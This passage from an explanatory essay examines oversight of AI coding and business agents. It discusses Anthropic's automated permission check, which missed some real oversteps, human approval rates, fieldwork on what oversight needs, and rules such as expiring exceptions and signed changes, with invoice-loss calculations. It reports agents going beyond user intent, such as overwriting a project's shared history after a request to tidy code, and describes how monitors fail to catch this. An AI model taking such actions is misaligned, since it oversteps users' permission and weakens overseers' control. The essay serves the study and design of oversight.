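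This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode. Those who approved actions manually may have been doing riskier work, and many may have had standing permissions that let some commands run unseen. The figures also cover only flagged sessions. If Anthropic's systems flagged automated-check sessions about 2.6 times as often as manual-approval sessions, the rate of serious harm across all sessions would be the same in both modes. A model did the grading, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result.

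The March version of the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up some code as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

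Anthropic wrote that switching to the check is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. In August, it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice fits the evidence. For routine commands, the check is probably safer than the realistic alternative, a person who approves almost everything. An expert who spends 20 minutes on a rare, important change may well do better than either.

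Oversight also depends on whether the software blocks an action or asks about it. In the trial with 113 people, the filter sent all seven oversteps to the participants, who approved 46% of them. If the software had blocked the ten actions it was unsure about, it would have stopped every overstep, but also three actions that the user needed. Blocking is therefore the better choice where a wrong action would do much more harm than a delay.

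An automated check can fall out of date too, for instance when a new agent makes mistakes that the check handles badly. A company should test the check with seeded errors after every update, as it does with human reviewers.

### What an automated check leaves out

In work published by the US research institute Data & Society in July 2026, Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. They conclude that effective oversight has four parts: knowing what the agent can and can't do, seeing what it does, controlling what it may do, and stepping in before a failure causes harm. An approval button is of little use to people who can't tell when something is wrong, but in their view, developers concentrate on stepping in because a button is easier to build than a clear account of the agent's work.

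A check for dangerous actions would miss an error that could occur in one of the laboratory's tasks. An agent had to label each frame of a video according to whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. Some programming languages count frames from zero and others from one. If the agent moves data between them without correcting for this, every label is off by one frame, but the program runs without errors and the graph looks plausible. The check would not block any of the agent's actions because none of them is dangerous.

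The lead researcher monitored such work with a simple graph of a walking fly's left and right leg movements. The legs alternate, so if the two lines don't, something has gone wrong. Passi and Singh recommend showing reviewers a few informative signs like this instead of everything the agent does. But this graph could miss the one-frame error, because the lines would still alternate.

Passi and Singh also want organisations to decide who may stop an agent, withdraw its access or make it redo the work, and to give those people time and training. Otherwise, the person who clicks "approve" may be blamed for a failure they had no real chance of preventing.

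The fieldwork gives convincing evidence of the kinds of failure that can occur, but it doesn't show how common they are or test whether reviewers with more knowledge and authority catch more errors. The findings also don't imply that people should keep approving every command. An automated check can stop an agent from deleting a database while an expert examines whether the agent's analysis makes sense. At the invoice company, software could compare account numbers and amounts with the original orders, and the reviewer could concentrate on whether the company received what it is paying for.

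### Preventing the next decline

A repaired approval process can decay again for the same reasons. Three rules could make this less likely, although nobody seems to have tested them together.

Exceptions should expire, and renewing one should require new evidence, not just a long record of approvals. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* suggests that software could learn from repeated approvals and propose a narrow standing rule, such as one covering messages to a single recipient. But *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals don't show that people want a permanent rule. The two ideas are compatible if the software only proposes the rule and someone checks a sample of the past actions before accepting it. At the invoice company, a supplier's exemption might end after six months unless an audit of its recent invoices finds few errors.

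Controls should tighten automatically when the catch rate falls. The invoice company could use the cut-off from its seeded-error test, 12 catches out of 20. The rule should limit what the agent can do or add a different safeguard, because sending the same reviewer more invoices after a poor result would make matters worse.

With a catch rate of 40%, the company loses 16,000 euros a month, against a tolerance of 10,000. If software that compares larger invoices with the orders stopped 70% of the wrong ones, and the reviewer still caught 40% of the rest, the monthly loss would be:

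4,000 + 5 × 30% × 60% × 4,000 = 7,600 euros

The first 4,000 euros are the small payments that nobody reviews. The calculation assumes that the errors left by the software are no harder for the reviewer to spot than the others. If they are harder, the loss will be somewhat higher.

Claude Code already has an automatic rule of this general kind. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user to approve actions. The rule doesn't take into account how well the user reviews, so it may hand control to someone who approves everything. A user who knows the check has just blocked several actions may pay more attention than usual, but Anthropic hasn't published a test of this.

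A named person should have to sign any change that lets the agent do more, including removing a safeguard triggered by a poor test result. The signer shouldn't be someone whose work the change would speed up. The request should include the same details as an entry in the register of exceptions, plus the measurements used to estimate the loss.

Suppose the finance director receives a request to raise the invoice company's approval threshold from 1,000 to 2,000 euros. Conditions are as they were at launch, and 40 invoices a month, averaging 1,500 euros, would no longer need approval. With an error rate of 5% and a reviewer who catches 80% of errors, the change would add 40 × 1,500 × 5% × 80% = 2,400 euros to the expected monthly loss. This would raise the total from 8,000 to 10,400 euros, which is more than the board accepts. The director could refuse the request or ask the board to accept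 a higher loss, but could not approve the request alone.
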